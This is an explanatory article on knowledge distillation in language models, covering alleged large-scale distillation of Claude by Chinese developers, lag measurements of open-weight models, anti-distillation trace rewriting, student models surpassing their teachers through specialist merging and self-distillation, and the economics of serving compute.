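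Lambert thinks Moonshot's and MiniMax's totals are large enough to improve a model meaningfully. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a set ten times as large would be reasonable. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

By 2026 DeepSeek had strong reasoning models of its own, so a small set of outputs from Claude would have added much less to them than R1's traces added to a 32B base model. Just 920 traces greatly improved that model because it had barely learned to reason at length and the traces contained R1's full reasoning.

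The number of exchanges is a rough measure. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task, and at 20 per task, MiniMax's 13 million would cover 650,000 tasks. The token estimates could count the same text many times, because each request usually repeats the earlier conversation. Some of the traffic may not have been for training. The US agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own software development. The figures could also be too low, because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models.

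At $20 per million output tokens, the list price of Claude Opus 5.5, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $3 million to $8 million, which is cheap if the data are useful. Lambert describes buying outputs as a way to get more computing power without buying chips, which appeals to companies that can't get enough of them. Reuters reports that distillation could weaken American chip controls for the same reason. Anthropic, however, concludes that the controls matter even more, because distilling at this scale also takes advanced chips.

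### How much distillation can explain

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The main technical objection is that a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly provides a starting point, and that the big gains come when a model then practices on its own attempts, which another model's outputs can't replace. The harder problems are building varied practice tasks and reliable ways to score them. According to the essay, Chinese developers could also pay local experts to write the starting data, as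 American developers already do, but buying it from a model is much cheaper.

R1-Zero supports this argument, since it learned to reason through RL without a teacher's traces. But in DeepSeek's own comparison, a 32B base model learned more from R1's traces than from a large RL run. Cutting off access to closed models would therefore probably slow followers down and make them use more computing power, but not put the same abilities permanently out of reach.

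Followers can also use other teachers. Lambert notes that the best teacher for a training recipe is often smaller than expected, which matches the experiments where QwQ-32B was a better teacher than far larger models. Developers can run an open-weight teacher themselves and collect its full reasoning and probabilities. Lambert thinks distillation from a closed model probably helps most when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

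Timing can also limit a teacher's influence. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model shows that a company can start collecting outputs within a day, so Moonshot could have used some Fable 5 data late in training, but that data seems unlikely to explain most of Kimi K3's ability.

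### How far open-weight models lag

If copying a model is easy, companies that copy should stay close behind the leaders. Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each major open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted the days between the two releases.

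| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release | Do the US agencies accuse the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 | Yes |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 | No |

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so lags at release are easier to compare.

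Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the software tasks that models can finish. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025.

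The longer lag in cybersecurity could mean that followers are better at copying the skills that popular benchmarks measure than at copying other skills. Closed models also often refuse to help with hacking, which would leave a student model less to learn from. But the lag could equally reflect what each developer chooses to train for.

A short lag is weak evidence of distillation. Meta was only 71 days behind in 2024, and the US agencies do not accuse it of copying competitors. There are many other ways to keep up:

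- Developers can reproduce published methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers this one of the main options for companies with little computing power.
- They have their own chips, researchers and data. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, add smuggled chips, purchased RL tasks, espionage, and staff returning from American companies.
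- Their engineers can use American models to write code and run experiments, which speeds up research even if no output goes into the training data.
- They can train heavily for well-known benchmarks. Lambert says that this makes Chinese models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

Raschka also notes that companies may have had private models with the same scores earlier. The true gap between the companies could then be longer than the gap between their public releases.

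ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted that progress would be slower as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Comparing ByteDance's models with Moonshot's or MiniMax's would not isolate the effect of the ban, because ByteDance is also far richer and has its own enormous supply of video.

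### The crackdown as a natural experiment

The Information reported in December 2026 that Chinese developers were rushing to distill Google's newest models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defenses (*Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*). According to *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026), the targets are Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, and Google has begun banning suspicious accounts. Google has not commented publicly.

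If the accusers are right about how much distillation matters, Chinese models released several months after the crackdown should fall further behind. The gap should grow most in coding and tool use, the skills the reported campaigns targeted, and at the companies that made the most requests. DeepSeek should lose less ground than MiniMax, and ByteDance almost none. If all of them fell behind by the same amount, another cause would be more likely.

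The shift to Gemini makes this a weaker test, because developers have replaced one teacher with another. But it allows a different test, because models trained on Gemini's outputs should start to share its strengths and weaknesses, and do relatively worse where Claude or GPT is better than Gemini. If Google also closes off access, a second change in the lag would be much more convincing than the first alone.

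It is too early to see any effect from the crackdown. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November with a shorter lag than Kimi K3, but Moonshot may have collected its training data before the crackdown. The lags in Raschka's comparison also vary by more than three months, so a change of a few weeks would be weak evidence.

Washington also announced tighter chip controls in mid-November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that chip controls and the crackdown together could cause a lag of up to nine months. A general slowdown would therefore not show which policy had worked. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies the most, while large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

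tilmanr and Schaeffer ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Followers that depended mainly on the outputs of the American models would probably catch up and then stall, while those with strong research of their own would keep improving.

### Making outputs harder to learn from

Besides blocking accounts, providers can alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The US agencies recommend subtle changes that make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards of this kind that would not make Claude worse for legitimate customers. Avoiding that harm is difficult when a provider can't be sure who is distilling.

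Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, tried to rewrite reasoning traces so that people can still read them but models learn less from them. A small model removes self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait" from each trace and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that leads to it. People can follow an argument in that order, but a student model trained on it learns to state conclusions before working them out. The rewriting adds about 4% to the computation needed to run the teacher.

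They trained students on about 17,000 original traces or on rewritten versions of the same traces. The table gives pass@1 scores in percent.

| Student | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, rewritten | GPQA-Diamond, original | GPQA-Diamond, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 29.8 | 25.9 |
| 7B | 32.7 | 22.1 | 43.2 | 38.0 |
| 14B | 43.8 | 25.8 | 53.3 | 47.0 |
| 32B | 54.2 | 46.9 | 61.2 | 55.7 |

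More data did not fully make up for the rewriting. The 7B student scored lower on AIME after training on 114,000 rewritten traces (28.5%) than after training on 17,000 original ones.

But rewriting the traces removed only about a fifth of the 32B student's improvement over the base model on both AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. This figure is approximate because the base model's scores come from Hu and colleagues' tests, which used somewhat different settings.

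Ding and colleagues did not train any student models on summaries of the traces. Companies that now show customers a short summary, or nothing, would give distillers more material if they switched to rewritten traces. A distiller might also be able to undo the changes by having another model restore the original order and style, but the experiments did not test this.

### Permission and the incentive to build teachers

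Some providers allow distillation on their own terms. Google, for example, offers it as a commercial service. A provider that sells distillation can limit what the buyer does with the student model.

Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues for giving Western developers a legal way to distill the best American models. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, has made a proposal for American open-weight developers. Under the current rules, Western developers can use Chinese open-weight models instead. Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with data generated by Kimi K2.5. If Kimi was trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's abilities could reach an American competitor by way of China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes other American developers that build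 products on Chinese models.

Any kind of copying, permitted or not, can reduce the reward for building a teacher in the first place. Suppose a model costs $F$ to develop and sells for $T$ months. It earns a profit of $r$ per month until a cheap competitor matches it after $L$ months, and a smaller profit of $m$ per month after that. The developer's total profit is

$$rL + m(T-L) - F$$

Whether copying discourages investment depends a great deal on how long it takes. In a hypothetical case, a model costs $1 billion to develop and sells for 12 months, bringing in $200 million a month until a competitor matches it and $50 million a month afterward. The developer loses $250 million if the competitor takes one month to match the model, but makes a profit of $50 million if it takes three months and $500 million if it takes six.

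In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe the fear that good open-weight models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins. Followers could suffer too if the leaders then spent less on research. Epoch AI argues that many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

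So far, though, the leading companies have kept investing. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, when open-weight models were only a few months behind. Its revenue might have been higher without those models, but its lead was evidently worth a lot. The competition also benefits customers by lowering prices.

Companies can protect their investment in their best model by keeping it private and selling only models distilled from it, since competitors can't distill a model they can't query. Lambert says leading companies already use internal models to generate training data. Keeping the best model private also means that customers can't use it.

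## Experiments in which students surpass their teachers

Some students score higher than their teachers. In nearly every such case, the training included something besides the teacher's ordinary outputs, such as a check for correct answers, a second teacher or a worked solution. Other results fit the view that distillation can only compress existing ability. R1's six students all scored below R1, and the companies accused of copying Claude and GPT have stayed months behind the leaders.

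### The argument for a ceiling

Distillation reduces the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Once the difference is zero, the student gives the same answers as the teacher, with the same frequency, and gets the same score. A larger student or more training can bring the difference closer to zero but not below it.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, made this precise by rewriting on-policy distillation as a kind of RL. In their version, training maximizes

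$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ is the student's attempt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the student before training. The first term rewards text that is more probable under the teacher than under the reference. The second penalizes the student for moving away from the reference. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the best possible student satisfies

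$$\log\pi_S=\log\pi_T+(\lambda-1)\,(\log\pi_T-\log\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Ordinary distillation sets $\lambda$ to 1. The last term then disappears, and the best possible student is the teacher itself.

A student can surpass its teacher if it learns from more than the teacher's raw outputs. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in half of its attempts. Eight attempts will include at least one correct solution 99.6% of the time, so a student trained only on solutions that pass an answer checker has a better target than the teacher's typical answer. Extra computation can also improve the target. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 in single attempts but 83.3% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. A student that learned to give that most common answer every time would beat the 7B model's single attempts.

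The student may also have strengths of its own. In the same-family scaling experiments, students beat smaller teachers because the students had larger base models. Even a teacher that is much better overall can be worse on particular problems. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, had an RL-trained 8B teacher and an untrained 1.7B student each attempt 7,496 problems eight times. The student did better than the teacher on 8% of the problems and equally well on 49%. Some of the 8% must be luck, but where the student really is better, copying the teacher could make it worse.

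Most students still fall well short of their teachers. RL had raised this teacher's score on four sets of competition problems by 26 points, while ordinary on-policy distillation raised the 1.7B student's score by 13 points and a 0.6B student's by 8. Chen and colleagues got better average results by using forward KL on problems the student had never solved and reverse KL on problems it had sometimes solved, and by training on only some of the tokens in each attempt. Sorting the problems this way requires knowing the correct answers. They also skipped problems on which the teacher had no advantage, but the gains did not come from that.

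### Merging specialists

A developer can also get past the limits of a single teacher by using several. Hugging Face observed that the teachers in this kind of distillation are usually no larger than the student. They are copies of the same base model, each with extra RL in one domain. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on a broad set of examples.
2. It copies the result several times and trains each copy by RL in a single domain, such as mathematics, coding or following detailed instructions. Separate teams can do this at the same time, each with its own rewards and settings.
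3. It freezes these specialists and returns to the model from step 1, which becomes the student.
4. The student attempts problems from every domain. The training software sends each attempt to the specialist for that domain, which scores every token, and the student learns from the scores.

An alternative is to train one model by RL on all the domains, either mixed together or one after another. Mixed training can improve one skill while weakening another, and sequential training can erase what the model learned earlier. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. IFBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. The last column gives the average share of the specialists' improvement that each method achieved.

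| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-Bench Verified | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist in each domain | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 47.8 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 33% |
| RL, one domain after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
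| RL on all domains together | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

The distilled student beat the mathematics specialist on AIME 2026 but lost to it by a wider margin on AIME 2025. In each specialist's domain, the student came close to that specialist but did not clearly beat it, as the ceiling argument implies when each problem has only one teacher. The student's advantage is that it combines all the specialists' skills in one model.

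Merging still requires the specialists' RL. The student leveled off after 25,000 to 30,000 attempts each in instruction following and coding, but each specialist had already used at least 150,000. The developer gains flexibility, because if one specialist's RL run fails, the others can continue.

The student did worse when Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a larger and much stronger teacher. The student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6%, below its score before training. With a different version of the loss, it fell to 0.4%. At the start of training, Qwen3-235B's predictions differed from the student's about five times as much as the specialist's did.

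*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that on-policy merging let a 1.7B student recover more than 96% of its teachers' performance on a set of agent tasks when the teachers were also 1.7B models, but only 73% when they were 8B models. Fine-tuning on the 8B teachers' answers recovered 99%, but it lowered the student's scores on other tasks by 15 points, compared with 3 points for on-policy merging.

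### Merging in large models

Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the merged student with the best teacher on each test. The table covers the tests for which Xiaomi had a separate specialist. In BrowseComp, the model has to search the web for facts that are hard to find.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
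|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| τ²-bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| τ²-bench, phone company | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat the best teacher on five of the seven tests, but its largest lead, 1.8 points on HMMT, is only about half a problem. It lost by much more on BrowseComp, where it gained only a third of the teacher's advantage. The BrowseComp teacher was the only one in the table that Xiaomi had made by fine-tuning instead of RL, which may have left it less similar to the student. On five other tests, the best available teacher was the student's own earlier version, yet the student's score for creative writing still fell by 3.9 points.

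The small wins may not come from merging at all. By default, Xiaomi adds a reward for the final result to the teacher's score for each token:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)}+\alpha A_{\text{reward}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the reward. Because the reward does not depend on the teacher, it can favor a correct attempt that the teacher would have scored badly. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), which describes the later MiMo-V2.5, explains that this allows the student to surpass any single teacher. MiMo-V2.5's teachers also include a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student from drifting on problems where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

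According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the entire mixed RL stage it had used for V3.2 with distillation from specialists. It trained more than ten specialists, some for different lengths of reasoning, and merged them into one student. DeepSeek matches each teacher's full distribution because scoring only the token the student chose gives a noisier signal and often makes training unstable. To avoid storing probabilities for about 128,000 tokens at every position, it saves the output of the teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities from that. For the larger V4 model, this means storing about one-eighteenth as many numbers.

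*GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai, describes distillation in which the teachers are earlier versions of the model itself. Z.ai trained GLM-5 in several RL stages, and later stages weakened skills learned in earlier ones. To restore those skills, Z.ai added a final stage that used the last version from each earlier stage as a teacher. Hugging Face notes that after fine-tuning a model on new material, Thinking Machines similarly uses the version from before the fine-tuning as a teacher. The distillation adds no new skills in either case, but the final model can still be better overall than any of its earlier versions.

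Nvidia turned to specialist teachers because its mixed RL covered so many domains that each contributed only a few examples to a training step. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes more than ten of these teachers, and some of what they taught came from models outside the Nemotron family. Nvidia trained the office-work specialist on recordings of a stronger model carrying out tasks. The initial fine-tuning data also included text from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Z.ai models. A student that surpasses its immediate teachers may therefore still be learning indirectly from a larger model.

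Upstage's Solar Open 2 is closer to pure distillation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a 250B model, with distillation as the only training objective at that stage. Only one specialist scores each attempt, so adding specialists does not increase the computation needed for scoring. This works less well for a task that needs two skills at once. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the developer has to decide which teacher applies, how much weight to give it and what to do when teachers conflict.

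### Where merged students fall short

A student distilled from several teachers can match them on the trained tasks and still get worse at harder ones. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems and distilled them back into the original model, separately and together. The single-teacher students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests. The table shows the average change in score from the original model on harder competition problems.

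| Training | Change on harder problems |
|---|---|
| RL on one set | −11.4 points |
| Distillation from one of those specialists | −8.6 points |
| RL on several sets together | −15.7 points |
| Merging several specialists | −11.2 points |

The students' loss did not come only from their teachers. A student taught by Qwen3-32B still lost 3.0 points on the harder problems, although that teacher generally did better on them than the original 8B model. The training problems seem to have been too narrow. When the researchers distilled from the 32B teacher on school mathematics problems mixed with 10% from a broader collection, the student beat the original model on all five tests. It also outscored its teacher on one contest, 100% to 95%, but that difference is probably only two problems.

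Combining skills was harder than acquiring them separately. In one experiment, a student learned from a coding teacher and a long-document teacher and improved at both skills. But on questions about long bodies of code, its score stayed at 44%, while its two teachers scored 50% and 58%. Another student's score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 6.6% to 8.1%, still below its teacher's 9.8%.

A second teacher can reduce the forgetting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues mixed in coding prompts on which the original model served as the teacher. This raised one student's AIME 2025 score from 60.8% to 67.5%, above both the original model, at 65.8%, and the RL specialist. The lead over the original model is only half a problem, so the evidence that the student recovered lost ability is stronger than the evidence that it surpassed both teachers. The experiments used small public datasets, and developers with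 broader training data may see less forgetting.

### Learning from the solution or a hint

Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains extra information, such as the hint in Cursor's training of Composer 2.5. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the extra information is a worked solution. The student attempts a problem without the solution. A frozen copy of the model, with the solution in its prompt, then calculates next-token probabilities at each position in the student's attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

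The teacher and student start with identical weights, but only the teacher has the solution in its prompt. If training works, the student outperforms the original model when neither is given the solution. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
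| RL, best result within 500 steps | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| Self-distillation, best result within 100 steps | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Self-distillation clearly helped the 1.7B model. For the two larger models, its lead over RL depends on picking the best result after seeing the test scores, which inflates the scores of both methods. After a fixed 100 steps, the 4B model had barely improved. But self-distillation used far fewer tokens. It made one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while RL made eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each, a maximum total about 125 times as large.

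The solutions came from OpenThoughts, a dataset of traces written by a more powerful model, so some of the new ability still came from outside the student. Fine-tuning on the same solutions lowered the student's scores, perhaps because the solutions were concise and it learned to write less reasoning. Self-distillation taught the student what was useful in the solutions without making it copy their style.

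Zhao and colleagues also found settings in which the method failed. The teacher and student disagreed most about stylistic words, which could outweigh the mathematical content in training, so the researchers limited how much any one possible token could contribute to the loss. Without this limit, the 1.7B model's performance collapsed. After 100 steps with reverse KL divergence, the model's AIME 2025 score fell from 36.7% to 35.0%, whereas with forward KL it rose to 41.1%.

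### Combining a teacher with rewards

A teacher can speed up reinforcement learning without being the target the student learns to match. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the correctness of the final answer to decide whether training makes an attempt more or less likely. In a successful attempt, the teacher only determines how much of the credit each token gets.

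Each token's weight starts as the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. The method then rescales the weights so that their geometric mean over the attempt is 1. If three tokens have ratios of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, their weights become 2.5, 1.3 and 0.3. Without rescaling, the student would learn little from a correct attempt whenever the teacher would have written it differently. The method uses ordinary RL on failed attempts, because the weights would increase the penalty on the tokens the teacher prefers. Using the weights on failed attempts as well lowered the 4B student's score by 8.8 points.

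The table gives average scores on ten mathematics tests. The teacher is an 8B model that had been through RL.

| Training | Qwen3-4B student | Qwen3-1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 39.9 |
| On-policy distillation | 56.0 | 44.8 |
| RL | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| Distillation and RL losses added together | 56.4 | 44.9 |
| Distilled RL | 59.0 | 46.5 |
| Teacher | 59.0 | 59.0 |

The 4B student equaled a teacher twice its size and scored higher on five of the ten tests. RL alone would have produced most of its improvement, and the teacher added only about 1.6 points. Adding the distillation and RL losses together worked worse for this student than RL alone. Plain distillation improved quickly and then leveled off, which is consistent with the ceiling argument, while Distilled RL kept improving throughout training. The 1.7B student stayed far below the teacher with every method, so using a reward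 did not overcome the limits of its small size.

Yang, Liu and colleagues surpassed the teacher in another way, by setting $\lambda$ to more than 1 in their formula. The student then moves further in the direction that RL moved the teacher. Suppose RL raised the probability of a good next step from 50% to 80%, and the only alternative was a bad step. The odds of the good step rose from 1:1 to 4:1. Setting $\lambda=1.5$ raises them to $4^{1.5}$:1, or 8:1, so the student would take the good step 89% of the time. If RL had mistakenly favored the bad step, the formula would exaggerate the mistake in the same way.

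In one set of experiments, a 4B student merged from mathematics and coding specialists outperformed all of them, which none of the other methods achieved. The method, extrapolation, added only a comparison of each specialist with the model it had started from. For a larger teacher, the best model to compare against was the teacher before reinforcement learning, which a developer often can't get. Extrapolation helped much less when Wang, Li and colleagues tested it with their 8B teacher, raising the 4B student's average only from 56.0% to 56.6%, 2.4 points below the teacher's.

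### Loops of search and distillation

If a model produces better results with extra computation than in a single attempt, it can learn from those results and then repeat the process from a higher level. The best-known example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017).

AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimated how good each move was and who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations. If the network gave a move a probability of 30% but the search spent 1,000 of its 1,600 continuations on it, training moved the network's estimate toward 62.5%. The network also learned to predict the winner of each game. The next games used the improved network, which made the search better.

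After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search (the teacher), but its network alone (the student) had only 3,055. That was close to the 3,144 of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had used search. In every round, the teacher's strength limited the student's, but this limit rose each time because the teacher contained the latest student. The method also had the advantages, which most work lacks, that the rules always determined who had won and that search reliably found better moves than the network did alone.

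Paul Christiano proposed a similar loop for questions whose answers are hard to check. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. In the distillation step, the model learns to give the combined answer directly. The model can then help answer harder questions in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested this in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), with simple programs in place of the person. The model learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The tasks had known solutions, so the experiments do not show whether errors would build up on questions that nobody can check.

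DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show part of such a loop in language models. According to its December 2024 report on V3, DeepSeek used an early R1-series model to write reasoning data for V3's fine-tuning. In a test on the older V2.5 model, this kind of data raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% and made answers about twice as long. V3 then supplied the base model and some of the training data for the final R1. But that base model came from before V3's fine-tuning on R1's reasoning, so little of what V3 had learned from R1 went back into R1, and the large gains in reasoning came from reinforcement learning.

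Merging specialists can also be repeated, with the merged student as the starting point for new specialists. Ma and colleagues ran a second round in mathematics and instruction following. On their scale, where 100% is the average level of the original specialists, the first student reached 94%, the new specialists 103%, and the second student 99%. RL raised the level in each round, and distillation passed on most but not all of the improvement. The second student's AIME 2026 score was slightly lower than the first student's.

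Nvidia also ran two rounds for Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), in the second stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super it limited the penalty on tokens to which the teacher assigned very low probability, to keep training stable once the student had learned from one set of teachers. Xiaomi describes the cycle as self-reinforcing, but two rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would continue.

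Earlier work on a simpler loop gives reason to doubt that language models could keep improving for as long as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh and colleagues repeatedly had a model write solutions, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the original model on them. Mathematics scores improved over more than one round, but most of the coding gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the coding results worse. The training problems stayed the same, so the model could overfit to them, whereas AlphaGo Zero created new positions and a stronger opponent with every round. A language-model loop would probably need a similar supply of new problems and a reliable way to check the answers to keep improving for that long.

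## Compute accounts: whether cheaper serving speeds up further progress

Distillation could speed up progress even if students never surpassed their teachers. When a student takes over requests from a larger model, it reduces serving compute, the computation a company uses to run models for users. The company can then use the freed chips for R&D compute, which covers experiments, synthetic data and the training of new models. Researchers can also use students to grade attempts in RL, write training data or test ideas with less compute.

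### How much compute students could free

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and splits them evenly between serving and R&D. It then introduces students that handle 80% of the traffic at a fifth of the large model's cost. Serving the same traffic now takes

$$50\times(0.2\times 1+0.8\times 0.2)=50\times 0.36=18$$

units instead of 50. If the company moves the other 32 units to research, R&D compute rises from 50 to 82, an increase of 64%.

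The large model still uses 10 of the 18 units, so reducing the students' compute per request even further could free at most 8 more. The share of the work they can take over matters more. Students are most likely to fail on long, difficult tasks, which use the most tokens. If the requests that only the large model can handle used half of the original serving compute, the students would free 20 units instead of 32.

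The company also has to train the models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. In the example, those shares would equal 5 to 11 units. Even if the company counted all of these runs, including those for teacher models, as compute used for distillation, it would still have a net gain of 21 to 27 units.

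That charge is too high in one respect, because the company would probably train its best model anyway. But it leaves out the experiments that make the teacher possible, which cost much more than the final run. Students alone should cost less. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o took 10 to 50 trillion trillion operations to train, and GPT-4o mini 1 to 10 trillion trillion. By the middle of each range, the small model took about a seventh as much. (It may not be a distilled model, and distillation would add the cost of running the teacher.)

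### How demand responds

The example assumes that traffic stays the same. If usage grows 2.8-fold, serving takes 50 units again and nothing is left over for research.

Some of that growth could come from the saving itself, if the company lowers its prices. Economists describe the response with an elasticity, $e$: when the price falls by 1%, usage rises by about $e$%. If the company passes on the whole saving, the average price falls to 0.36 of its old level and usage rises by a factor of $0.36^{-e}$. Serving compute is then

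$$50\times 0.36\times 0.36^{-e}=50\times 0.36^{\,1-e}$$

| Elasticity | Growth in usage | Serving compute | Left for R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 18 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 30 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 2.3-fold | 41 | 59 |
| 1 | 2.8-fold | 50 | 50 |
| 1.3 | 3.8-fold | 68 | 32 |

The student models free compute only if the elasticity is below 1. Above 1, a company with a fixed number of chips would have to take some from research to meet demand. But its revenue would grow by the same factor as its serving compute. At an elasticity of 1.3, revenue rises by 36%, and a company that can rent more chips could use part of the profit to expand research. A company could instead leave its prices unchanged and keep the whole saving.

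If a company cuts its price by more than its costs have fallen, the elasticity of demand has to be even lower for total compute use to fall. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, but the efficiency gains it gave figures for would lower serving costs by only about 30%. If costs fell by only that much, Luna would use less compute after the price cut only if the elasticity were below about 0.2.

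Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the elasticity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the cost of compute was falling quickly but usage was rising faster, so total spending kept growing. Axios called this a Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief Krishna Rao, describes the price cut for Claude Opus 4.5 as a deliberate use of the same effect. But rising usage doesn't prove that the elasticity is above 1, because the models also got better and more people learned to use them, so usage would have grown at the old prices too.

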